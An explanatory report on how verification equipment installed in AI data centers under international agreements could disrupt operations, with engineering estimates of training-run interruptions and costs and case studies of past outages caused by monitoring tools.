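# Operational disruption from monitoring equipment in AI data centers

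## What would monitors install in an AI data center, and where?

Operational disruption from monitoring equipment is the harm that meters, network taps, cameras and seals could do to a working AI data center, such as a tripped circuit, a degraded link, a delayed repair or a halted training run. Governments that agreed to limit or declare large AI projects would want to check on each other, and many published schemes for doing so put equipment inside the data centers. The host is the company or state that runs the monitored data center (some papers say "prover"). The verifier is the foreign state or international body that wants assurance. A monitoring device is any meter, tap, sensor, camera or seal installed on the verifier's behalf.

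There is no public record of treaty equipment of this kind in a data center. Claims about the disruption it would cause therefore rest on engineering data, outages caused by ordinary monitoring tools, and the practice of arms inspectors in other industries.

Interest in monitoring AI data centers is political, because whether an AI agreement is feasible can depend on whether anyone can verify it, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes. *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) considers a demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set size, and may not carry out such a run unmonitored. A cluster of thousands of chips draws power, moves data and needs cooling, so it is easier to watch than, say, a biology laboratory. But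 monitoring might also cover how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are computing, which could reveal how fast a rival can mobilize its computing power.

When employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweighed the harms, but still recommended faster work on verification technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, argues for such work in *Recent work on AI workload verification* because, with today's tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down, and better tools would let them turn back on. If so, the host should compare a monitored data center with one that is shut down, and a few hours lost to monitoring seem minor. The same lost hours seem much worse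 under an agreement that only asks for declarations, because the data center would otherwise run normally.

The technology consists of paper designs and early experiments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches it reviewed needed years of research before use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, found many of the technologies unbuilt or untested and called for pilot programs. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) reported on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people discussed small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. Participants at a larger workshop in May 2026 heard about initial measurements of AI chips' power signatures, but its organizers wrote in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that many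 of the approaches were not yet ready to deploy at scale. Three months later, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

Chip makers already have a simpler kind of check. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that tracks chips to combat smuggling, with a location accuracy of about 20 miles at best. A chip's location doesn't show what it computes, and the schemes that try to determine that are the ones that would install equipment inside the data center.

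### The power path

From outside, a data center often looks like a big, windowless warehouse (Axios *AI+*, 2026). Inside are rows of racks, tall cabinets full of servers that carry the AI chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, the largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the capacity of the largest site doubles about every seven months.

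Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers step it down, and switchgear, a bank of heavy breakers, divides it among the halls and cuts off any section that develops a fault. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially batteries with electronics, supplies power during an outage until backup generators start. Busways, enclosed metal bars that usually run above the rows, carry the current to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that the servers use. The order of this equipment varies between sites, as does the amount of duplication, which determines whether a technician can switch off one feed while the racks run on another.

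Most of the proposed meters would sit at the far end of this path. Baker and colleagues propose recording the power draw of the AI chips and comparing it with the work the host has declared. Chips that use more power than that work needs may be doing something else as well. Keeping error bars small could require one sensor or network tap per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. For scale, the paper cites an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A verifier who tolerates larger errors could use one sensor per rack. Baker and colleagues think these could be simple sensors that do not interfere with operations. That is plausible for a current transformer, a ring around a conductor that measures alternating current without breaking the circuit. It is much less obvious for an inline meter, which the measured current flows through.

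Power-line filters are a second kind of device that could disrupt operations, and they deserve at least as much attention as meters. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends them because a dishonest host could send signals along the power cables to smuggle data past the network taps. Each filter carries the full current of the racks it supplies, so if it burns out, those racks lose that feed. The high-grade filters on sale today are low-volume products, assembled and tested mostly by hand, and the draft lists a version fit for mass production among its open problems.

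### The data path

Traffic that crosses the facility's edge is called north-south traffic, and traffic between machines inside is called east-west traffic. The facility has several internal networks. A frontend network connects servers to users and to the systems that manage them, and a storage network carries training data and checkpoints, saved copies from which a run can restart. A compute network joins chips in different racks so that they can work on one model. Within a rack, many current machines use copper cables for the fastest links.

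Network traffic is easier to monitor at the data center's edge than inside it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center, compared with roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for optical taps inside. The inside taps would probably have to record random samples because the traffic is too heavy to capture in full.

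Monitors could install passive or active taps. A passive tap is an unpowered optical splitter that diverts part of a link's light to a monitor, which weakens the signal the machines receive. An active tap is a powered device in the link that receives each signal and sends it on. The system overview uses passive taps to copy traffic. It draws a perimeter around each pod, a group of a few hundred chips, and lets the pod communicate only through its frontend link. A minimal device computes hashes, or fingerprints, of the copied traffic and sends only those to the verifier, while the host keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data inside a sealed evaluation room in the host's building. The room may be no bigger than three racks.

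The same link also passes through what the draft calls an active warden, a device that rewrites packet headers and timing so that nobody can hide messages in them. The warden sits directly in the path of the traffic and needs power. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of ran on a reprogrammable network switch. A treaty would probably call for a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which does not exist yet.

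A perimeter around a single pod suits inference (answering users' requests), because each pod can do it alone. A large training run spans many pods, so the verifier can widen the perimeter, perhaps to the entire cluster, or tap the storage and compute networks, where traffic is far heavier and a warden's delay would hurt performance. Widening the perimeter disrupts the data center less because it leaves the fast links between chips untouched, but the verifier also sees less. Optical taps don't work on copper links, which carry electrical signals rather than light. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping everything the chips exchange would require redesigning proprietary hardware next to the chips, some of it in the same package.

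Scher and Thiergart describe a blunter intervention, a bandwidth limit that would leave, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. This would be enough for inference but not for efficient large-scale training. The limit needs a choke point in the network but no access to the host's code, and it is meant to slow down any host that wants to train.

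### The heat path and the building

Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. In air-cooled halls, fans draw cold air from one aisle through the servers and blow it into another. In the densest AI racks, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to a second loop or to outdoor coolers. Cooling therefore depends on clear openings for air and on hoses that technicians can reach.

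Sensors are a minor burden, and enclosures are a larger one. Baker and colleagues mention temperature and electromagnetic readings alongside power, and their paper also includes tamper-proof server housings. The system overview calls for enclosures that installers could retrofit at scale, to stop radio signals from carrying data around the taps. Any server enclosure can also obstruct airflow, cooling hoses and repairs.

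Other equipment monitors the room. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Cankaya adds access controls, possibly guards, and sensors that detect suspicious radio and acoustic emissions but send the verifier only an alarm.

### Beside the plant, across it, or in its path

What a device can break depends mostly on how it touches the plant.

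| Contact with the plant | Proposed devices | What operators already use for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Beside it | Cameras, radio and acoustic sensors, temperature sensors, current transformers | Security cameras, temperature and leak sensors, current transformers in switchgear |
| Across it | Seals, tamper-evident enclosures | Locks and cabinet doors; few close equivalents |
| In its path | Inline meters, power-line filters, passive splitters, active taps, wardens, bandwidth limits | Meters built into UPS units and rack power strips; switches and firewalls; optical taps in some networks |

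The passive splitter does not fit neatly in its row. It is only glass and has no power supply to fail, but the link's light passes through it.

Most of this hardware is ordinary. Operators meter power at several levels for billing and capacity planning, and they monitor temperatures and coolant flow because chips throttle or shut down when they overheat. Network taps have long been used outside AI. Cankaya cites a Deutsche Börse installation with 60 devices that tap and timestamp exchange traffic in Frankfurt, and a wiretap appliance installed at roughly 100 American service providers. These examples support the claim that taps can run alongside demanding networks, but they are weaker evidence about the links between AI chips, which are faster.

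The larger difference from ordinary data center equipment is that the verifier owns the monitoring equipment. If an operator's own rack meter misbehaves, a technician can bypass it and order another. If the host bypasses the verifier's meter, this opens a monitoring gap, a period in which the verifier has no valid data, and the host may have to explain it to a foreign government. The host also has reason to distrust the equipment. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and suggest keeping them off the internet so that a verifier could not easily send a command to many at once.

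### When disruption can happen

The first disruption comes from installation, which involves equipment already in use. Fitting a splitter requires unplugging a fiber. Fitting an inline meter or a filter requires shutting off the circuit, and even a clamp-on ring usually requires opening a panel with live conductors behind it. Hosts schedule such jobs for maintenance windows, planned periods in which equipment may be off, but these will not always fit Cankaya's goal of deploying in weeks or months rather than years. The draft lists how to install the taps securely and where they get their power as open questions.

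Monitoring equipment can disrupt operations even when every device works as designed. A splitter diverts some of the signal's light, a warden adds delay, and an enclosure may restrict airflow. One optional check interrupts work. To verify that a machine holds no hidden data, the verifier has the host fill its memory with random noise and then asks for samples back. The system overview estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a whole pod's working memory and hours for the solid-state drives.

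The effect of a device failure depends on the device's contact with the computing equipment. If a camera fails, the verifier loses its view but the computing continues. A warden that loses power can take its link down, and because the chips in a large training run advance in lockstep, one lost link can hold up thousands of them. A false alarm can also do damage if the device is designed to act on it. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip on detecting tampering. Milder faults cause trouble as well. A hash mismatch may come from cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and as Cankaya points out, the mismatch alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

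Servers break and hosts replace them, so repair and removal continue for as long as the agreement lasts. The system overview assumes continuous records of who enters the building and which devices they handle, so every server swap also involves the verifier. Inspectors would also remove monitoring parts at random. The draft would make the optical components hot-swappable (replaceable while the system runs) so that a laboratory can take them apart at short notice. Unless the traffic has another route, though, a link still goes down while a splitter is being replaced. The repair log is also sensitive. War on the Rocks notes that patterns of outages and chip availability may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, which gives a host some reason to say little about a fault, even when the monitoring equipment caused it.

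## How much of a training run stops when one part fails?

When one part fails in a conventional large training run, the whole run stops, because the chips work in lockstep, an approach called synchronous training. Even without monitoring devices, large runs already go through several interruptions a day, each of which stops the job and forces a restart. The harm from monitoring therefore depends on how many interruptions it adds and how long each one lasts.

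### From one failed part to a restart

A frontier model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model and its training data among thousands of chips. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates gradients, which are numbers used to adjust the model's parameters. The chips then add up their gradients in a collective operation, an exchange that requires a contribution from every chip. No chip can start the next step without the total. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds.

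If a chip, server or network link fails during the exchange, the other chips wait until a timer runs out, after 60 seconds in Meta's system. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), detecting such a failure involves a compromise, because healthy chips also drift out of step and can set off false alarms. The operator must then find the faulty part among thousands of machines. Meta's engineers wrote a tool that traces which chips are waiting for which. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of them.

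Next the job needs a replacement. Handing all its chips back to the company's scheduling system and asking for a new set can take up to five minutes. Standby servers make this much quicker. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly documented model on 480 chips, with four spare servers kept alongside the 60 in use and one swapped in whenever a server failed.

The chips then have to reconnect. With Meta's customized software, this took 17 seconds for 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000, while *FFTrainer* cites a case of 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 chips. Every chip then loads the latest checkpoint, and the first training step can take several minutes because the software has to prepare data and compile code again. Finally, the run repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint. If a warden on one of these links loses power, it can set off the same sequence as a dead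 chip.

### How often large runs stop

Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 16,000 chips, remains the usual baseline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times over a 54-day period. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected stops. The run still spent more than 90% of its time training.

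Later runs have done better. A Meta job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, according to Salpekar and colleagues. With eight chips to a server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours, nearly the same interval as for Llama 3, which used half as many chips. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, kept a 9,600-chip job training 97% of the time, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Lockwood, who collects published failure data, quotes Google's account of its Gemini models, in which faster recovery raised the share of time the largest job spent training from 85% to 97%.

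| Training job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | – |
| Meta, Llama 3 | about 16,000 | 3.1 hours (unexpected only) | over 90% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, fully synchronous | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The figure for 1,024 chips comes from a Meta study cited in *TrainMover* (2024). The 18-minute figure is somewhat uncertain, since Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another. At the rate per server in their own 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip job would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. They don't explain the difference, but perhaps a cluster that spans several buildings fails in new ways.

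Hosts also stop training on purpose. Over three months, ByteDance counted 9,582 manual restarts across all language-model training jobs on its platform, mostly to change code or test new settings. It also counted 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one. Maintenance interrupted the Llama 3 run about once a day. If a verifier's technicians could swap devices during stops like these, the host would lose little extra training time.

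### Chips, networks and power

Chip faults are the most common cause of interruptions in the records. In the 32,000-chip job, faults in the chips' main memory caused 22.9% of the 678 interruptions, while network switches and cables caused 36, or 5.3%. In the Llama 3 run, network switches and cables caused 35 of 419, about 8%, according to Lockwood. So if taps and wardens doubled the number of network interruptions, the total would rise by 5% to 8%. The true share of network faults may be higher, because Meta (2025) warns that the network's complexity can lead engineers to blame the wrong part.

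New hardware can also quickly change what causes interruptions. Faults in PCIe devices, which include the chips and other components attached to a server's internal connections, were negligible in one generation of Meta's system but caused 18% of interruptions in the next. A single firmware bug caused a growing number of storage-drive failures.

Power faults barely appear in these counts. The 32,000-chip list has no category for them, and cooling accounts for two interruptions. Power faults are rare, but one can stop a whole building. Meta's engineers explain this risk for the tent-like structures that now house some of its chips in @Scale's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025). One medium-voltage switch feeds the whole structure, so a fault in that switch, or maintenance on it, cuts power to everything inside.

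Conventional Meta buildings have two power feeds. In March 2022, a current transformer failed on the utility's side of one site, causing an explosion and fire at the substation, and one feed was out for two days. No servers lost power because the other feed carried the load. Substation equipment works at much higher voltages than the clamp-on rings a verifier might fit near the racks, so the accident is little evidence of how often those rings would fail. It does show why the host would care whether a verifier's meter or filter is on a duplicated feed.

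Synchronous training also strains the power equipment, because thousands of chips start and stop at the same moment. Malik (2026) reports on the damage in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. An unnamed person who helps finance data centers told Carrier Management (2026) that some have uptime closer to 80%. That is thin evidence, but if the figure is right, some hosts would be adding monitoring devices to data centers that are already far less reliable than Meta's.

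### How parts and checkpoints add up

If a part has a mean time between failures of M hours, n such parts fail at an average rate of n/M per hour. The interruption rate is the sum of these rates over every part whose failure stops the job. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a mean time between failures of about 50,000 hours for one H100 chip. A run with 16,384 of them would therefore stop about every three hours, which matches the interruption rate of Llama 3's training run.

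*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 of Meta's newer racks, each with 36 trays of two chips and some equipment shared by the whole rack. It assumes that each tray fails every 20,000 hours and each rack's shared equipment every 10,000 hours. If every rack were in use, the trays would cause 1.84 interruptions an hour and the shared equipment 0.10, for a total of one interruption every 31 minutes.

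Checkpoints limit how much work an interruption destroys, but saving them takes time. If each save pauses training for a time δ and the run saves once every τ, saving takes up a share δ/τ of the run. An interruption destroys half an interval of work on average, so if interruptions come every M on average, repeating the lost work takes up a further share τ/(2M). The total is smallest when τ = √(2δM), known as the Young/Daly rule. For example, if δ is 30 seconds and M is three hours, the best interval is about 13 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up about 7.5% of the run. If monitoring devices made interruptions 3% more frequent, the best interval would be only about 12 seconds shorter.

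Saving a checkpoint has since become so quick that restarting a job takes longer than repeating the lost work. In the cluster that Quirk and colleagues model, the job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, and each one pauses training for 50 milliseconds. An average interruption takes about nine minutes: 60 seconds to detect the fault, six minutes to restart and 125 seconds to repeat lost work. The Young/Daly rule would give an interval of about 14 seconds, which is shorter than the 20-second steps in Meta's 100,000-chip work. But more frequent checkpoints could eliminate at most the two minutes of repeated work.

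### Why count interruptions instead of downtime

A host and verifier would need to agree on how to measure the damage. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, moved away from the obvious measure, downtime. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2019) explains that many short reboots barely change total downtime but still disrupt customers whose work can't tolerate a break. Total downtime also grows with the number of machines, so it can't show whether a service is getting worse.

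Azure's Annual Interruption Rate is the number of interruptions per 100 machines per year. It equals interruptions divided by machine-days, multiplied by 365 and by 100. Machine-days include only the time when machines are running, so that slow repairs don't lower the rate.

In synchronous training, one brief fault can force thousands of healthy chips to restart. If a monitoring device reset a link for two seconds every day, that link would be down for about 12 minutes a year. But if each reset crashed the job and each restart took nine minutes, the entire cluster would lose about 55 hours a year. According to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit Meta's Drew Alduino on AI Networking Reliability Walls*, Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, cared less about whether an optical component fails than about "whether the link stays up".

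Assuming eight chips to a server, the Llama 3 run had about 142 interruptions per 100 servers per year and the 32,000-chip job had about 84. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) gives about 10 for Azure's virtual machines (rented shares of a server). The comparison is loose because Azure counts interruptions to individual virtual machines, while Meta counts interruptions to a job.

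The interruption rate gives a two-second reset and a two-day outage equal weight. *Deoxys* (2024), which describes a system for dealing with unhealthy cloud servers, reports that the system's developers also track average downtime. A host with monitoring devices in its power and data paths would need both figures too.

### What 10,000 extra devices would cost

In an illustrative example, a job on 16,000 chips is interrupted once every three hours, or about 33 times per 100 hours. The verifier then adds 10,000 inline devices, such as meters, filters or active taps, and the failure of any one of them stops the job. If the devices have a mean time between failures of 1,000,000 hours, about one of the 10,000 fails every 100 hours, which raises the number of interruptions by 3%. (The mean time between failures describes how often failures occur across a population of working devices, not how long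 one device lasts.) If the mean time between failures is 100,000 hours, about one device fails every 10 hours, and interruptions rise by 30%.

Goodput is the share of paid-for computing time that produces lasting training progress. If λ is the number of interruptions per hour of running and L is the number of hours lost to each one, then each hour of progress requires λL hours of recovery, and goodput is 1/(1 + λL). The table uses Quirk and colleagues' figure of nine minutes per interruption, and also includes a case in which the job waits six hours whenever a monitoring device fails.

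*Dark Gigawatts*, a newsletter article by occamedge, reports that SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. At that price, 16,000 chips cost about $62 million a month.

| Monitoring devices | Time lost per device failure | Time between interruptions | Goodput | Extra cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 hours | 95.2% | – |
| Fail every 1,000,000 hours | 9 minutes | 2.9 hours | 95.1% | $84,000 |
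| Fail every 100,000 hours | 9 minutes | 2.3 hours | 93.8% | $830,000 |
| Fail every 1,000,000 hours | 6 hours | 2.9 hours | 90.1% | $3.2 million |
| Fail every 100,000 hours | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 60.6% | $21 million |

The length of the wait matters more than how reliable the device is. A device that fails ten times as often but lets the job restart within minutes causes about a quarter as much downtime as a reliable one that holds up the job for six hours. *SIGMA* (2025), which concerns training on newly introduced chips, uses a six-hour recovery as its example, which would leave a 2,048-chip job with over 12,000 idle chip-hours. It seems a wait that long could easily happen if the host can't bypass a failed device without permission and the verifier's technician is in another city. A spare device already wired in, or a right to bypass the broken one for a few hours, would help the host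 more than a tenfold improvement in reliability.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because not every device failure would stop a job. Alduino said that a failed plug-in optical module on the network between racks may take down a single link, and traffic can easily take another route. The number of devices could also be much smaller. With 72 chips to a rack, 16,000 chips fill about 220 racks. If each rack had one power filter that failed every 100,000 hours on average, the filters would add an interruption only about every 19 days.

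The estimate could also be far too optimistic, because it treats failures as independent. Ten thousand identical devices would run the same firmware, so a bug like the one in Meta's storage drives could stop the job repeatedly until someone found it. The devices would be new, and *SIGMA* reports frequent disruptions when training on newly introduced hardware. A treaty that required equipment within months would leave little time to find the weak units.

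Slow devices may be costlier than broken ones. Meta (2024) describes servers that run slightly slow as "extremely damaging" because the rest must wait for them. On the numbers above, a device that slowed every step by 1% would cost about $620,000 a month, seven times as much as failures across all 10,000 devices if each averaged 1,000,000 hours between failures. A 1% slowdown could be hard to notice, since throughput in the Llama 3 run varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day as the chips slowed down in the midday heat. A 3% rise in interruptions could also be mistaken for chance. In a research note on taps, Cankaya requires that they not "significantly harm" the speed or reliability of the network, and on these figures even a 1% slowdown could count as significant harm.

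### When the rest of the run can keep going

With some newer methods, a failure stops only part of the training run. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into 12 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model on 8,192 chips. The replicas train on different data and exchange gradients after each step. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training. The returning replica copies the model's current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, so that it ends the step in the same state as the others.

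Meta tested this on 98,000 chips by killing one replica. Salpekar and colleagues conclude that the full cluster stalls for about three minutes per failure instead of ten. With a failure every 18 minutes, effective training time rises from 44% to 80%. (The published formula contains a misprint, 11/18 where 11/12 is needed, but the 80% is right.)

The three-minute figure seems to be a forecast rather than a measurement, though. In the test, all training stalled for about three minutes when the replica died and for another 100 seconds when it returned. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of the stalled time to a software bug and to a system that smooths abrupt changes in power draw. They have fixed the bug and found a solution for the power system, but they had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stalls, the same formula gives about 72%, still far better than 44%.

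With this method, if a monitoring device fails and affects only one replica, the run loses three minutes of the whole cluster's time and seven minutes of one-twelfth of it, equivalent to about 3.6 minutes of the whole cluster instead of ten. If several replicas share the device, the loss can be larger. Meta's engineers recommend in @Scale that the groups of equipment that can fail together match the units of a training job. A verifier could follow the same rule by making sure that no tap, filter or enclosure serves chips from more than one replica.

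Spare servers are a simpler remedy, but expensive. In the configurations that Quirk and colleagues compare, only 66% to 69% of total chip time is productive, partly because spares sit idle until something breaks. According to Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, companies may buy 10% to 20% more hardware than they need as a buffer. Under an agreement, spares would also have to sit inside the monitored perimeter from the start, because a standby server that had to wait for an inspector before joining the job would lose its main advantage.

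Epoch AI argues that failures won't limit the size of training runs, and Meta's results support this as long as recovery keeps getting faster. It is less clear which method would best handle the failure of a monitoring device. According to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had compared the main fault-tolerance methods on the same cluster under the same schedule of faults. Meta found that its method caused no lasting loss of quality in the finished model, but it tested this on only 256 chips.

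### Why inference is less fragile

A single pod can handle inference alone, so many copies of a model typically run at the same time. If one copy fails, the system can send new requests to the others. Users may notice a delay, but no run has to start again from a checkpoint.

Even the affected copy may keep running. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a serving system that reconfigures itself after a chip fails and continues on the remaining chips. The paper reports tests on an eight-chip server and simulated failures across 64 chips. Meta's web services have enough spare capacity to lose a block of servers drawing up to 3 megawatts without affecting users, though losing two blocks at once would probably take down the entire region.

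A failure at the edge of the data center disrupts inference more than training, because every request and answer crosses the edge. If a warden on the only frontend link failed, users would lose the service immediately, but a training run might continue for some time if its data and checkpoint storage were in the same building. A host that mainly serves users would therefore want a second warden on a separate link, while a host that mainly trains models would worry more about devices on the storage and compute networks.

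## Has monitoring equipment caused outages before?

Ordinary monitoring tools have caused several large outages, including one that took ChatGPT down for hours. The best-documented cases involve software, and the physical ones mostly involve fire protection systems, which monitor a room and act on what they detect. These cases show how monitoring can go wrong, but they are little help in estimating how often a verifier's devices would fail.

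### OpenAI's telemetry outage

On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's write-up, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, traces the outage to a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements from machines. The company had installed it to make its systems more reliable.

OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many machines. Each cluster has a data plane, the machines (or nodes) that do the work, and a control plane, the servers that administer the cluster. The new service was supposed to measure the control plane in detail. Its configuration unintentionally made every node send the control plane requests that took a lot of work to process, and each request took more work in a larger cluster.

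The load therefore grew much faster than the cluster. If the work each request creates is proportional to the number of nodes, and every node sends requests, the total load is proportional to the square of the number of nodes, so a cluster of 2,000 nodes would generate 400 times the load of a test cluster of 100. At OpenAI, thousands of nodes sent requests at the same time and overwhelmed the control planes of most of its large clusters.

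OpenAI had tested the service a day earlier on a staging cluster, which engineers use to try out changes, but the problem appeared only in clusters above a certain size. OpenAI had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use in every cluster, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

A cache then hid the damage. Programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, a directory that translates names into network addresses and depends on the control plane. Each node keeps copies of recent answers, so programs kept working until the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. By then the rollout had gone much further. As the copies expired, the nodes all queried the directory servers, which added to the load.

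Engineers received an alert at 3:13 p.m. and identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. The fix was to remove the new service, but this required the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to access. They shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface and added more control plane servers, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they identified the cause, and the last at 7:38.

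Afterwards, OpenAI promised to introduce changes in phases and to monitor the health of the clusters as well as the services running on them. It also planned to test its systems with deliberate failures, create an emergency way to access the control plane, let the data plane run longer without the control plane, and restart clusters faster. Phased rollouts would have limited how many clusters failed, but emergency access would have helped most after they failed.

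### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs a program, called a sensor, on each customer's computer to watch for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company sent its Windows sensors an update to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

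The update contained patterns for the sensor to compare with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had defined a new type of pattern with 21 inputs, while the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months because every earlier pattern accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the patterns in the update required a particular value, so the sensor looked for a 21st input, read an invalid part of memory and crashed Windows.

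CrowdStrike's own tests had also accepted any value for the 21st input, and the program that checked updates assumed that all 21 inputs existed. The company also put each version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification program, but only with the update files available at the time, so certification did not cover later files. Certifying a verifier's device would leave the same gap if someone could change its settings afterwards.

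CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the faulty file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Part of the sensor loads early in Windows startup to catch malware that starts before other programs, so an affected machine could crash again every time it restarted.

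Some machines downloaded the corrected file before the next crash. For the others, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* told technicians to start Windows in safe mode, delete the faulty file and reboot. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that technicians had to do this by hand on each computer unless an administrator could automate it. Over 97% of sensors were online again by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

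### A monitor that lost contact with its server

An older outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, may be closer to what a treaty device would face. Each AWS storage server ran a small program that reported maintenance data to a collection server. The data wasn't urgent, and AWS had designed the system to tolerate gaps in it.

In October 2012, AWS replaced a broken data collection server, but the new address did not reach all of its internal directories. Some reporting programs on its storage servers kept trying to contact the old server, and a bug caused them to gradually use up the storage servers' memory. Several days later, many storage servers ran out of memory at the same time, and the system couldn't find enough healthy ones to take over (AWS, 2012). Customers' storage began to fail at 10:00 a.m., and engineers didn't find the cause until 3:10 p.m., partly because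 the automatic recovery created so much activity.

A verifier's device could easily lose contact in the same way because of a network fault, a diplomatic dispute or a deliberate decision to keep it offline, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Its designers should therefore test how it behaves after weeks without contact. AWS's remedies included limits on how much of a server's resources a low-priority program can use. A monitoring device with its own processor and memory would have such a limit built in, so a memory leak would crash only the device.

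### When fire protection stops the servers

Fire protection systems have caused outages because they act automatically. In September 2017, a system at one of Microsoft's European data centers released inert gas during routine maintenance. The air handlers then shut down, as intended, and the rising temperature caused some machines to switch themselves off. Customers had trouble reaching some services for nearly seven hours, according to *How a Fire Alarm Caused a Glitch for Microsoft's Azure Cloud* (Darrow, 2017).

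In 2021, a fire suppression system delayed a repair at an AWS data center in Frankfurt. The air handlers had failed, and staff would normally have restored cooling before any customer noticed. But the suppression system, which should respond only to smoke, went off with no fire. Staff evacuated, and the gas removed oxygen from the sealed hall. According to DCD's *AWS Frankfurt shuts down when safety systems evacuate staff, block access*, they had to wait about an hour for the fire department to inspect the building and for the air to become breathable again. The outage lasted three hours. AWS then disabled the suppression system until it could find out what triggered it, and relied on other fire protection.

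DCD, a trade news outlet, also listed two fire suppression failures in 2018, one at a data center that served Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges and another at the State of New Jersey's data center. These cases provide little evidence about cameras or meters that only record, but better evidence about devices that would respond automatically to a suspected violation, like the enclosure that could destroy a chip if it detected tampering.

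### Sensors, cooling and power work

In August 2019, a cooling control system failed at an AWS site in Tokyo. While switching from one control computer to another, the system had to exchange information with the cooling equipment and the temperature sensors. A bug in third-party software caused far too many of these exchanges, and the control system stopped responding, according to AWS's account in Tech Monitor. Several redundant cooling systems failed as a result, and some servers overheated and shut down. The chillers came back 2 hours and 45 minutes after the first shutdowns, according to the AWS update in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. The danger came from connecting the sensors to the system that ran the cooling, and there is no sign that the sensors themselves were faulty. A verifier could avoid this danger by giving its sensors their own network.

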